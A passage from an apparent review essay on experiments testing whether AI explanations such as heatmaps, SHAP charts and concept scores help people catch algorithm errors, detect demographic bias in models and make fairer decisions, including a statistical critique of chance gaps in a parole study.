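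At the strictest setting, the share of false matches that people accepted varied almost twofold between the four algorithms, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider how easily people can catch an algorithm's errors as well as how many it makes. Their suggestion is sensible, but the ranking of these algorithms is uncertain because each had only three false pairs at each setting. A couple of unusually good lookalikes could have produced much of the difference.

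The design is a good starting point for testing explanations. The researchers wanted unbiased judgments, so they did not show volunteers the algorithm's decisions, and the results can serve as an unaided baseline. At the loosest setting, people accepted only 8.5% of the false matches without help, so even a perfect explanation could prevent only those errors. Pairs from the strictest setting make more sense for a test because they leave explanations more room to help. The pairs are also real errors by commercial algorithms, with no artificially altered faces.

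Unlike in deepfake detection, a reviewer who checks face matches sees only pairs that the algorithm has already matched, so its verdict is always the same. A heatmap that marks similarities between the two faces will support the match whether it is true or false. To help people reject false matches, an explanation would probably have to show differences as well.

### Contextual bias and the order of evidence

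Contextual bias occurs when information from outside the evidence influences how an examiner interprets it. *GenAI Mirage* (Casu, Guarnera and colleagues, 2023) reviews experiments on this bias in several forensic fields. In one experiment, irrelevant DNA results influenced how people matched fingerprints. In another, background information about a case affected what digital forensics examiners observed, and examiners given identical data reached inconsistent conclusions.

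Casu and colleagues also describe a murder case in which it mattered whether a car had carried a passenger. A technical consultant whose task was to look for a passenger identified a face in a few frames of surveillance video. Casu and colleagues think it was a reflection. They showed frames from the video to 15 students without context and asked what they saw. The students gave 165 answers and identified a human face with certainty in only two. This illustrates how much expectation can influence what people see in a blurred image, although it was not a controlled experiment and the students were not forensic consultants.

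A heatmap is more relevant than somebody else's DNA result because it concerns the images the examiner has to compare, but it can still bias the comparison. An examiner who first sees a red patch around the eyes is likely to start there and may interpret an ambiguous detail as confirmation. Afterwards, nobody can find out what she would have concluded without the heatmap.

This is a problem if an investigator or a court treats the algorithm and the examiner as two separate sources of evidence. The volunteers in the false-match experiment answered "same person" for 67% of the true matches and 21% of the hardest false ones. They were about three times as likely to give that answer for a true match as for one of these false ones, so their answer adds evidence to the algorithm's decision. If a reviewer always agrees with the algorithm, the answer is equally likely in both cases and adds no evidence.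 A second reviewer who has seen the same heatmap may not be much of a check either, because both reviewers may make the same mistake.

The simplest protection is to have examiners record a judgment before they see any AI output, as Groh and colleagues did with videos. Their results also suggest that combining independent judgments improves accuracy. Individual recruits were right on 66% of the videos, but the average of their answers was right on 76%. Averaging helps only if people make different mistakes, so it would help less if everyone had started from the same heatmap.

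There is a reasonable argument for showing the heatmap first. If its main benefit is to draw attention to a detail that people overlook, it may come too late once an examiner has made up her mind. Participants in the video experiment left three-quarters of their answers unchanged. This order might therefore make final decisions more accurate, but the examiner's opinion would no longer be independent. Which order is better depends on how often the heatmap reveals something useful and how often it misleads, so it has to be tested.

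In reviews of possible fakes, a heatmap might also encourage unnecessary suspicion. Casu and colleagues propose the name "impostor bias" for a tendency to assume that genuine images, audio and video are AI-generated, though they did not measure how common it is. If a heatmap colours the most influential region of every image red, a suspicious reviewer may take the red on a genuine photograph for evidence of a defect.

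### A trial with trained examiners

An experiment could measure both the benefit of a heatmap and the loss of independence. Trained face examiners would compare pairs of faces that an algorithm had matched at a strict setting, half true matches and half false. Each examiner would work under six conditions, with different pairs in each.

| AI output | Before the examiner's judgment | After the examiner has recorded a judgment |
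|---|---|---|
| Match decision only | A | D |
| Match decision and heatmap | B | E |
| Match decision and a heatmap from another pair | C | F |

In conditions D, E and F, examiners would record a first judgment from the pair alone before seeing the output, and could then revise it. These first judgments would provide the unaided baseline, so a separate group would not be needed. The heatmaps from other pairs would be placebos. They would look normal, since most heatmaps for faces highlight the eyes and nose, but would contain no information about the pair on the screen. The researchers would vary the order of the conditions between examiners and use the same certainty scale as Edakoth and colleagues.

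Comparing B with A, and E with D, would show whether the heatmap improves the final decision, while comparing B with C, and E with F, would show whether the heatmap's content matters. The researchers would report d′ and both kinds of error.

The researchers would measure the loss of independence by comparing the answers in B with the first judgments in E. If examiners accepted, say, 15% of false matches on their own and 25% when they saw the heatmap first, the heatmap would have drawn them towards the algorithm's errors. The researchers could also check how often two examiners accept the same false match. If this happens more often in B than would be expected by chance, given the higher error rate, a second examiner who sees the same heatmap is a weaker safeguard than a laboratory might think.

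Detecting a rise from 15% to 25% would take about 250 decisions on false matches in each condition, or 1,500 in all. Fifty examiners could supply these if each judged 30 false matches and 30 true ones. The sample would need to be somewhat larger because decisions by the same examiner or about the same pair tend to be similar. It should also include well over a hundred different false pairs so that a few lookalikes could not decide the result. Finding that many examiners would be difficult, but lay reviewers would be a poor substitute. Trained examiners compare faces feature by feature and probably catch more false matches without help, so they may gain less from a heatmap, or be better at recognising when it is wrong.

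## Do explanations help people notice that a model is biased?

A forensic reviewer decides one case at a time, but demographic bias is a pattern across many cases. Explanations might reveal the pattern, for instance if heatmaps often highlight people's faces when the model is supposed to recognise their occupation. To test whether people notice, researchers need models whose bias they already know.

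Researchers usually introduce the bias by training a model on data in which an irrelevant cue appears with the right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with photos of wolves that had snow in the background. Researchers can also use existing models whose bias they have measured beforehand. They then show the models to people, give only some of them the explanations, and count how many in each group call the biased model biased.

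These studies also need to include an unbiased model and count how often people wrongly call it biased, because an explanation can make people more suspicious without helping them tell a biased model from an unbiased one.

### Measures of demographic bias

Researchers measure how biased a face detector is by comparing its results between groups. In this invented example, the detector has checked 200 photographs of older people and 200 of younger people.

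| | Older people | Younger people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 32 of 40 | 40 of 50 | |
| Genuine photographs flagged | 32 of 160 | 15 of 150 | |
| Share of all photographs flagged | 32% | 27.5% | 4.5 points |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% | 0 points |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in how often the model gives a certain output; here it is 4.5 points. Error-rate gaps are differences between groups in how often the model makes each type of mistake. This detector misses fakes equally often in both groups but wrongly flags older people twice as often as the other group.

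Different measures of bias can give conflicting results. If the developers cut the false-alarm rate for older people to 10%, both error-rate gaps would disappear. The detector would then flag 24% of older people's photographs and still flag 27.5% of younger people's, because a larger share of the younger people's photographs are fake. Someone could reasonably call this detector biased or unbiased, so researchers have to tell participants which gap they mean.

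### Learning that a model relies on the background

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps help people learn what a classifier relies on. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. In the first task, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, and most groups also saw heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps, and repeated this cycle three times. The classifier was wrong on half of the photographs, so being able to tell huskies from wolves did not help participants predict its answers.

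The researchers scored each type of heatmap with the formula

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) ÷ P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here f(x) is the classifier's answer for a new photograph x. ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of someone who has studied K photographs with heatmaps, and ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is that of someone who has studied the same photographs without them. After 15 photographs, people were right 84.1% of the time with Grad-CAM and 62.9% without heatmaps, so Utility-15 was 84.1 ÷ 62.9 = 1.34. The overall Utility score combines the three cycles.

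The other two tasks used classifiers without a planted bias. One distinguished two plant families by leaf details such as veins, and the other often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The placebo was a heatmap of whatever stands out in the picture.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
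| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

\* Significantly better than no heatmap.

Grad-CAM was the best method for the huskies and wolves but scored lowest for the foxes. The plain gradient, which marks the pixels where a small change would most affect the output, tied for last among the real heatmaps for the dogs and tied for first for the leaves. A developer therefore cannot assume that the best method on one task will be the best on another.

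Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps fail when the highlighted regions look alike in both classes. This would explain why heatmaps helped with snow and grass but not with two kinds of fox. Demographic bias may often resemble the fox case, because a heatmap over a face cannot show whether the model responded to the person's age, sex or expression.

Participants in the husky experiment were also not asked about bias, and people can predict a classifier's answers without concluding that it is faulty. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) tested this more directly by having people identify which attributes of synthetic images a model used. It compared two kinds of explanation (counterfactuals and groups of images that share a concept) with a simpler baseline. According to Colin and colleagues, neither kind helped.

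### Cues that people already suspect

Even someone who recognises the cue has to decide whether it is a reason to reject the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at pictures of dogs with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then rated whether they would recommend selling the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

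When the classifier relied on the background, most people said that the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected. They gave this classifier a median rating of 2 or 3, depending on the type of heatmap, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound classifier. They rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1 or 2, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. The heatmaps seem to have made people doubt the background-reliant classifier without convincing them to reject it. All participants saw heatmaps, so the experiment does not show how much of this doubt the heatmaps caused.

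In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a group without explanations. They also told only some of their 200 participants that the classifier might rely on spurious cues, which predict the answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. The median ratings, on the same scale, were as follows.

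| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious model. Still, the heatmaps and the concept scores made people less willing to recommend it, while their median rating of the sound model stayed at 4. This result is somewhat better than the paper's title suggests. The training examples lowered the ratings of both models, so they seem to have made people more sceptical in general.

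Among people who were warned, only those given concept scores rejected the model that relied on a spurious cue. To produce these scores, someone supplies example images of a concept, such as stripes, and the method measures how often that concept pushes the model towards a given answer. Because someone has to choose the concept, the method can confirm a suspected cue but can't reveal one that nobody has thought to test.

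Heatmaps have a similar limitation, since they can mark a cue only in images that contain it. They can also highlight a cue that the model does not use. Adebayo and colleagues added a small text tag to images and compared the heatmaps with an ideal one that marked only the tag. For dog breeds, the similarity to this ideal was 0.71–0.88 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73–0.81 when it did not. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore not conclude that the model used it. When the cue was a blurred background, no heatmap method reliably revealed it, even to someone who knew about it.

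*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. Its evidence comes from scoring explanation methods, so it doesn't show whether people would notice such cues.

The results with a warning are probably more relevant to demographic bias, because most auditors already suspect that a model might treat people differently by sex, ethnicity or age. The results without a warning matter more when the model uses a proxy feature that nobody has linked to any of these traits.

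### Clinicians with a biased AI

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, planted biases in medical models and tested the models with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three causes was. They judged two patients without AI and then six with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions.

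One biased model assigned anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Another predicted heart failure for overweight patients, as Axios reported in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients.

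Clinicians were 73.0% accurate on their own (95% interval 68.3% to 77.8%). With the AI, their accuracy changed by these amounts.

| AI model | Heatmap | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may have done nothing, or they may have prevented up to about two-thirds of the harm, but not all of it. The Hospitalist reported that most of the harm came from a loss of specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients did not have.

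Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice something was wrong because the heatmaps were "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the condition. But a heatmap that colours the bones does not show that the model has inferred the patient's age from them. The clinicians also saw only three predictions from a biased model, which gave them little chance to discover a pattern. The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, so the result does not show how many clinicians noticed something wrong but followed the advice anyway.

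### Why one explanation is weak evidence of a group difference

Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, compared heatmaps with accuracy by group. They trained five classifiers to tell doctors from nurses, varying the proportion of men and women in the training pictures. For each classifier, they examined 200 heatmaps and counted those that highlighted the face, head, hair or gender-specific headwear instead of features such as clothing or a stethoscope.

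| Training pictures | Male doctors | Female doctors | Male nurses | Female nurses | Heatmaps suggesting gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All doctors male, all nurses female | 81.0% | 62.8% | 57.0% | 77.5% | 38 |
| Three-quarters of doctors male, of nurses female | 77.8% | 72.9% | 76.6% | 79.1% | 40 |
| Balanced | 79.4% | 82.2% | 77.3% | 72.1% | 32 |
| Three-quarters of doctors female, of nurses male | 71.4% | 77.5% | 84.4% | 72.1% | 36 |
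| All doctors female, all nurses male | 66.7% | 86.0% | 85.9% | 53.5% | 38 |

The accuracy figures make the bias of the first and last classifiers obvious, but the heatmaps hardly do. For each of these two classifiers, 19% of the heatmaps suggested bias, compared with 16% for the balanced one. If an auditor thinks she is equally likely to have the first classifier or the balanced one, seeing a heatmap that highlights the face raises the probability that she has the biased one only from 50% to 54%. Even across all 200 pictures, the two classifiers differ by only six such heatmaps, which could be due to chance.

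Part of the problem is that an explanation is about what influenced one output, whereas demographic bias depends on whether outputs or error rates differ between groups. A classifier can use a person's face and still get their occupation right. It can also treat two groups differently without the explanation highlighting anything suspicious. For example, if the photographs of one group are darker or blurrier, the classifier may make more mistakes on them, but there is no particular part of the image for a heatmap to highlight.

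Measuring a model's error rates for each group is often no more work than checking its explanations. Tong and Kagal found that checking a heatmap took about as much effort as labelling the picture with the person's gender, and an auditor with labelled pictures can calculate accuracy for each group. For the face detector in the earlier example, about 200 genuine photographs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false-alarm rates of 10% and 20%.

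Error rates also have limitations, because an auditor needs to know who belongs to which group and can compare only the groups she has thought of. The comparison also doesn't show why the model treats them differently. Explanations could suggest cues to investigate, and in principle one heatmap can point to several. But when Tong and Kagal trained a basketball classifier to favour both men and red jerseys, most heatmaps highlighted the jersey and shorts, and the effect of gender was hard to estimate. A sensible auditor would therefore use explanations to form suspicions and error rates to check them.

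### Explanations that summarise many cases

An explanation can cover more than one case. Nguyen, Michels and colleagues (2024), in *NOMATTERXAI*, point out that individual predictions cannot show how biased a model is, and based their explanation on 500 online comments. Their program replaces words with opposites, such as "he" with "she", and checks whether a text classifier's output stays the same. The more the classifier relies on gender, the less often its output stays the same.

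The researchers had three classifiers with measured gender bias of 17.1%, 5.5% and 0.7%. They showed participants two at a time, with a sentence stating how often each one's decisions stayed the same when a program changed the gender words, and asked which was less biased. They recruited 149 people and excluded 29 for failing an attention check or answering too quickly.

| Bias levels of the two classifiers | Difference | Estimated share who ranked them correctly | p-value against guessing |
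|---|---|---|---|
| 17.1% and 0.7% | 16.4 points | 64% | 0.026 |
| 17.1% and 5.5% | 11.6 points | 72% | 0.003 |
| 5.5% and 0.7% | 4.8 points | 90% | below 0.001 |

The shares are estimates calculated from the published test statistics, assuming each answer was scored as right or wrong. People did better than guessing on every pair, but they did best on the smallest difference and worst on the largest. If they had been responding only to the amount of bias, the order should have been the reverse. This might be because the groups of participants differed, or because participants were confused about whether a high percentage was good or bad.

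The experiment also had no group without the explanation. People who saw only the measured bias levels could presumably have ranked the classifiers at least as well. Because the actual participants always had to choose between two classifiers, the results do not show how often people would call the 0.7% classifier biased if they saw it alone. The experiment is still good evidence that many people can use a simple summary of a model's behaviour, which is more than most experiments with heatmaps have shown.

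A program can also look for patterns across explanations. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested one that finds sounds recurring in the explanations of many recordings. The researchers planted five misleading sounds in the training data, and the classifiers learned to rely on four of them. The program clearly identified three of those four, described the fourth (wind) only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. People may read explanations differently from a program, and *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), a study of hate-speech classifiers, found signs of this when people audited 48 predictions for racial bias.

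An experiment can also tell people about the bias outright, as *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) did for parole decisions. People then don't have to discover the bias, so the question is whether they correct for it.

### Explanations that make bias harder to notice

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, while predicting a pass for everyone would have been 94.8% accurate. The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and some background on the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles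 of similar candidates.

No participant worked out that the model used only race and gender. The added information was all correct, but none of it revealed this. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other two groups. People who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than the group with the least information did.

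Correll and colleagues deliberately chose misleading information, so their result does not apply to explanations in general. The groups were also small, and the experiment had no fair model for comparison, so it is unclear whether the extra charts made people worse at recognising bias or just less critical. But the experiment shows that an accurate explanation can still lead people away from noticing an extreme bias.

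Explanations that reveal which features matter can help people notice bias. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 818 non-experts, using LIME, SHAP and other tools to explain loan decisions. The better people understood a biased model, the more biased they thought it was and the less they trusted it. Stating the influence of each feature helped people detect bias more accurately, though the effect was small (0.22 standard deviations). However, simpler charts made people see more bias even when they understood the model equally well. One survey question was whether the model included "potentially discriminating factors", and a person could answer yes for any model that takes sex as an input, even if it treats men and women alike.

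Explanations may also be less faithful for some groups than for others. In *Are Explainability Tools Gender Biased?*, Huber, Fang and colleagues (2023) studied detectors meant to recognise when someone holds up a photograph or wears a mask to fool a face recognition system. They deleted the pixels that a heatmap marked as most important and measured how much the detector's error rose. A bigger rise means the heatmap found pixels that mattered. With a detector trained only on men, the heatmap method Grad-CAM scored 0.119 for men and 0.110 for women. With one trained only on women, it scored 0.118 for men and 0.125 for women.

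These differences are small, and a second test gave a different pattern. When the researchers started with a black image and added the most important pixels first, the heatmaps worked better for men with all the detectors, even the one trained only on women. Nobody has shown that gaps of this size affect a reviewer's decisions. If larger gaps exist, people might find it hardest to spot the model's mistakes in the group it already treats worst.

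Such gaps can also differ between hospitals. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined explanations from a system that assesses surgeons' skill, grouping surgeons by the size of the prostate glands they operated on. The explanations were more reliable for one group at the first hospital, equally reliable for both at the second, and more reliable for the other group at the third. A hospital would therefore have to check the explanations on its own cases.

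A developer may want to hide a bias. Researchers have shown that developers can manipulate feature attributions and give a biased model explanations that make it look fair, a practice known as fairwashing. An auditor who relies on the developer's explanations can be misled this way. She is better protected if she chooses the test cases herself and measures the model's outputs and errors for each group, because a misleading explanation does not change those.

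## Do explanations lead people to make fairer decisions?

Someone who has noticed that a model is biased still has to decide, case by case, which of its recommendations to change. A loan officer may know that a model underrates women, but the model may still be right when it predicts that a particular woman will default.

People often follow a biased AI without correcting it. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an earlier hiring experiment in which people chose evenly between racial groups without AI, but picked the candidates favoured by a race-biased AI up to 90% of the time. Professional experience does not seem to prevent this. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission group involved in the study, reports that the fair AI reduced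 gender bias but did not eliminate it.

### Direct and indirect bias in loan decisions

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) measured both whether people recognized a model's bias and whether they corrected for it. The 350 participants predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time, with recommendations from a model biased against women. The applicants came from the lending site Prosper, but the researchers invented their genders so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, which the model used directly. Others saw the applicant's university instead, and the model used attendance at a women's college as a proxy for gender.

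Everyone judged five men and five women. The model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay. The researchers measured fairness with the ratio

parity = share of women accepted ÷ share of men accepted

which was 0.67 for the model. Under US anti-discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. More than half of the participants also saw an explanation, a bar chart of how far each feature pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late".

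After the first ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the 80% rule. Some participants who saw universities also learned which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. In the table below, a negative number in the third column means that people correctly rated the model as less fair.

| What the researchers added | Feature that carried the bias | Change in fairness rating | Change in parity |
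|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Gender | −0.89* | −0.13* |
| Explanations | University | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Disclosure of bias, for people without explanations | Gender | −0.29 | +0.09 |
| Disclosure of bias and of the college link, for people without explanations | University | −0.42* | +0.06 |
| Disclosure of bias, for people with explanations | Gender | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Disclosure of bias and of the college link, for people with explanations | University | −0.66* | +0.16* |
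| Explanations and disclosure of bias, compared with neither | Gender | −1.01* | +0.01 |
| Explanations and both disclosures, compared with neither | University | −0.46* | +0.03 |

\* Statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Explanations helped people recognise the direct bias, based on gender, but not the indirect bias, based on university. In both cases, explanations made decisions less fair, because people accepted fewer women (13 percentage points fewer with the gender bias, 7 with the university bias) and about as many men as before. Participants' written reasons suggest how this happened. Without explanations, people relied on their own opinions of colleges, and one had "never heard of Kenyon College". Some people who saw explanations judged colleges as the model did and wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

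Among people who saw explanations and universities, the disclosures raised parity, but by little more than enough to undo the harm from the explanations. People who had both explanations and disclosures recognised the bias better than people who had neither, but their decisions were only about equally fair. Some deferred to the model even after the disclosure, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

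The evidence for the disclosures is weaker than the evidence against the explanations. Everyone judged the second ten applicants with a disclosure, so practice or the fairness questions participants had just answered may have contributed to the improvement. Parity rose by 0.06 among people who got the full disclosure without explanations and by 0.16 among those who got it with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. The scoring may also understate how much people tried to correct the bias, because many who recognised it chose "neutral", which the researchers counted as agreeing with the model.

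Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, also found that explanations made decisions less fair. Their participants acted as travel agents and bid for one-night stays in New York with Black or White hosts. A bid succeeded only if it met the host's secret minimum price, and the agent then earned half of the client's remaining budget. Some participants saw an AI's estimate of the minimum price, either alone or with SHAP colours showing how each feature, including the host's race, influenced the estimate. Bids were less fair across racial groups when people saw explanations and when the AI was more biased.

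The payment rule may be part of the reason. Among comparable listings, those of Black hosts actually were cheaper, averaging $135 a night against $162. A participant who learned from the explanation that a host's race lowered the estimate could therefore expect to earn more by going along with the bias and bidding less.

### Which recommendations people override

Explanations can also make decisions look fairer without helping people find the model's mistakes. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked 600 people to judge from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same 14 biographies with the same AI recommendations. The AI was right about eight, and its six errors all followed gender stereotypes. It labelled three women who were professors as teachers and three men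 who were teachers as professors.

One group saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw highlighted words, each group from a different model. The researchers had trained one model on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other on words that predict gender, such as "husband" and "wife". They then chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so both models made the same biased errors, but only the model trained on words that predict gender looked biased.

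Participants rated the model with highlighted gendered words as less fair than the one with highlighted job-related words (2.5 against 3.5 out of 5). They also overrode it more often, by 4.5 percentage points, according to Gallaga in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from the University of Texas. But they overrode correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (59.5% without highlights, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words).

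The gaps between men and women did change. Without highlights, people mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers but only 22% of the men, a gap of 19 points. Highlighting gendered words reduced the gap to 10 points, because people mistook women for teachers less often and men more often. Highlighting job-related words widened it. An explanation that looked harmless made people follow the stereotype more, although the recommendations were just as biased.

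Part of the improvement with gendered words may come from the choice of biographies. The AI was wrong about three of the four women professors and right about all three men. If people override a share q of recommendations at random, they misjudge 0.75 − 0.5q of the women and q of the men, so that

gap = 0.75 − 1.5q

Raising q from 35% to 40% would cut the gap from 22.5 to 15 points and lower accuracy by less than one point. Tossing a coin for every biography would eliminate the gap. If the AI were usually right, overriding it just as indiscriminately would lower accuracy much more. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that the types of errors shifted and that people did not get better at spotting wrong recommendations.

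### Parole decisions with charts of the AI's bias

The most favourable result comes from *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. Daish, Dix and colleagues had 48 people from the United States decide whether to grant criminals parole. Half were Black and half White, with equal numbers of men and women. The cases came from COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants that records who later reoffended. The researchers copied each criminal history across races and sexes so that every group reoffended equally often.

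Each participant worked under three conditions, in varying order. They made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation to grant or deny parole, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI was biased, against which ethnic group, and how much each feature contributed. Both the recommendations and the charts were simulated. The recommendations were correct half the time, and the numbers in the charts were randomly generated, so the charts could not help anyone tell whether a recommendation was wrong.

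Daish and colleagues calculated the absolute difference in each participant's accuracy between two groups of candidates. Someone who was right about three of four Black candidates and two of four White ones had a gap of 25 points, as did someone with the opposite result. The average gap between races fell from 26.6 points when participants decided alone to 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the charts, and the gap between sexes fell from 24.5 to 17.2 and 11.0. Overall accuracy stayed close to 60%. The researchers conclude that the charts made people fairer, but say it is unclear why.

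### The gap that chance alone produces

A simpler explanation is that participants made more decisions in the later conditions. Suppose every decision has a 60% chance of being right, whatever the candidate's race. In the first condition, a participant judges four candidates of each race. The probabilities of getting 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 right are 2.6%, 15.4%, 34.6%, 34.6% and 13.0%. Combining these for the two races gives the probability of each possible gap between them.

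| Gap in accuracy | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.2799 |
| 25 points | 0.4425 |
| 50 points | 0.2134 |
| 75 points | 0.0575 |
| 100 points | 0.0066 |

The expected gap for a completely unbiased person is therefore

0.4425 × 25 + 0.2134 × 50 + 0.0575 × 75 + 0.0066 × 100 ≈ 26.7 points

The gap due to chance shrinks with more decisions, because good and bad luck even out. The same calculation gives a gap of 19.2 points for eight candidates of each race and 13.7 for sixteen. It can also be used for the share of reoffenders to whom people wrongly granted parole, although each group then has only 2, 4 or 8 relevant cases. The chance figures for that measure are based on an assumed error rate of 40%.

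| Average gap, in points | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI (16) | With AI and chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, between sexes | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Accuracy, between races | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| **Accuracy, expected by chance** | **26.7** | **19.2** | **13.7** |
| Reoffenders granted parole, between sexes | 36.6 | 27.1 | 18.2 |
| Reoffenders granted parole, between races | 34.4 | 26.0 | 19.8 |
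| **Reoffenders granted parole, expected by chance** | **36.5** | **26.7** | **19.2** |

In all three conditions, the reported gaps are about what unbiased people would produce, so the results give no good reason to think that the charts made anyone fairer. Some of the accuracy gaps are slightly smaller than expected, which could happen if people judged non-reoffenders more accurately than reoffenders, because each group contained equal numbers of both. The figures do not prove that participants were unbiased, since with so few decisions the measure barely changes when bias is present. If a participant had a 65% chance of being right about one race and 55% about the other, the expected gap in the first condition would rise only from 26.7 to 27.8 points.

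The number of decisions may also explain why people seemed to get better at choosing whom to deny parole. The reported share of denials that were correct rose from 45% when people decided alone to 53% with the AI and 63% with the charts. But if half of the candidates reoffend, someone who is right 60% of the time must be right about at least 56% of denials. An average of 45% suggests that the calculation gave a score of zero to participants who denied nobody parole. Participants who made fewer decisions would be more likely to deny nobody.

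Before the experiment, Daish and colleagues checked whether the unequal numbers could distort their results. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates artificial data many times over, and found that the variability from the design was "non-significant". They describe this check in two sentences, without giving any figures or stating which measure the simulation used, and do not mention it in the appendices. They had switched from signed to absolute gaps after pilot studies. A simulation with signed gaps would have shown no difference in the average, but one with absolute gaps and 48 unbiased people should show a significant difference between the first and third conditions more than nine times out of ten.

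The simplest remedy is to have people make the same number of decisions in every condition. For the existing data, the researchers could repeatedly draw eight decisions from each participant's later conditions, two for each combination of race and sex, and recalculate the gaps. They could also use a pooled signed measure, such as accuracy for White candidates minus accuracy for Black candidates across all participants. Chance differences in opposite directions then cancel out, so the expected value for unbiased people is zero however many decisions they make.

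Real biases can cancel out too, which is why Daish and colleagues chose absolute gaps. If half of the participants favour Black candidates and half favour White ones, a signed average will miss it. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, offer a way around this. They show that common measures of the differences between groups are too high on average, especially when groups are small, and correct the variance between groups by subtracting the part that comes from sampling. For two groups, the same idea gives

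corrected squared gap = (a₁ − a₂)² − a₁(1 − a₁) ÷ (n − 1) − a₂(1 − a₂) ÷ (n − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are a participant's accuracy for each group and n is the number of decisions per group. The average is zero for unbiased people and positive if individuals are biased in either direction. Estimates for single participants would be very noisy, but researchers could compare the averages between conditions. In an example with income data, Lum and colleagues found that differences between groups were significant with the uncorrected measures but not with their correction.

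### Choosing a fairness measure in advance

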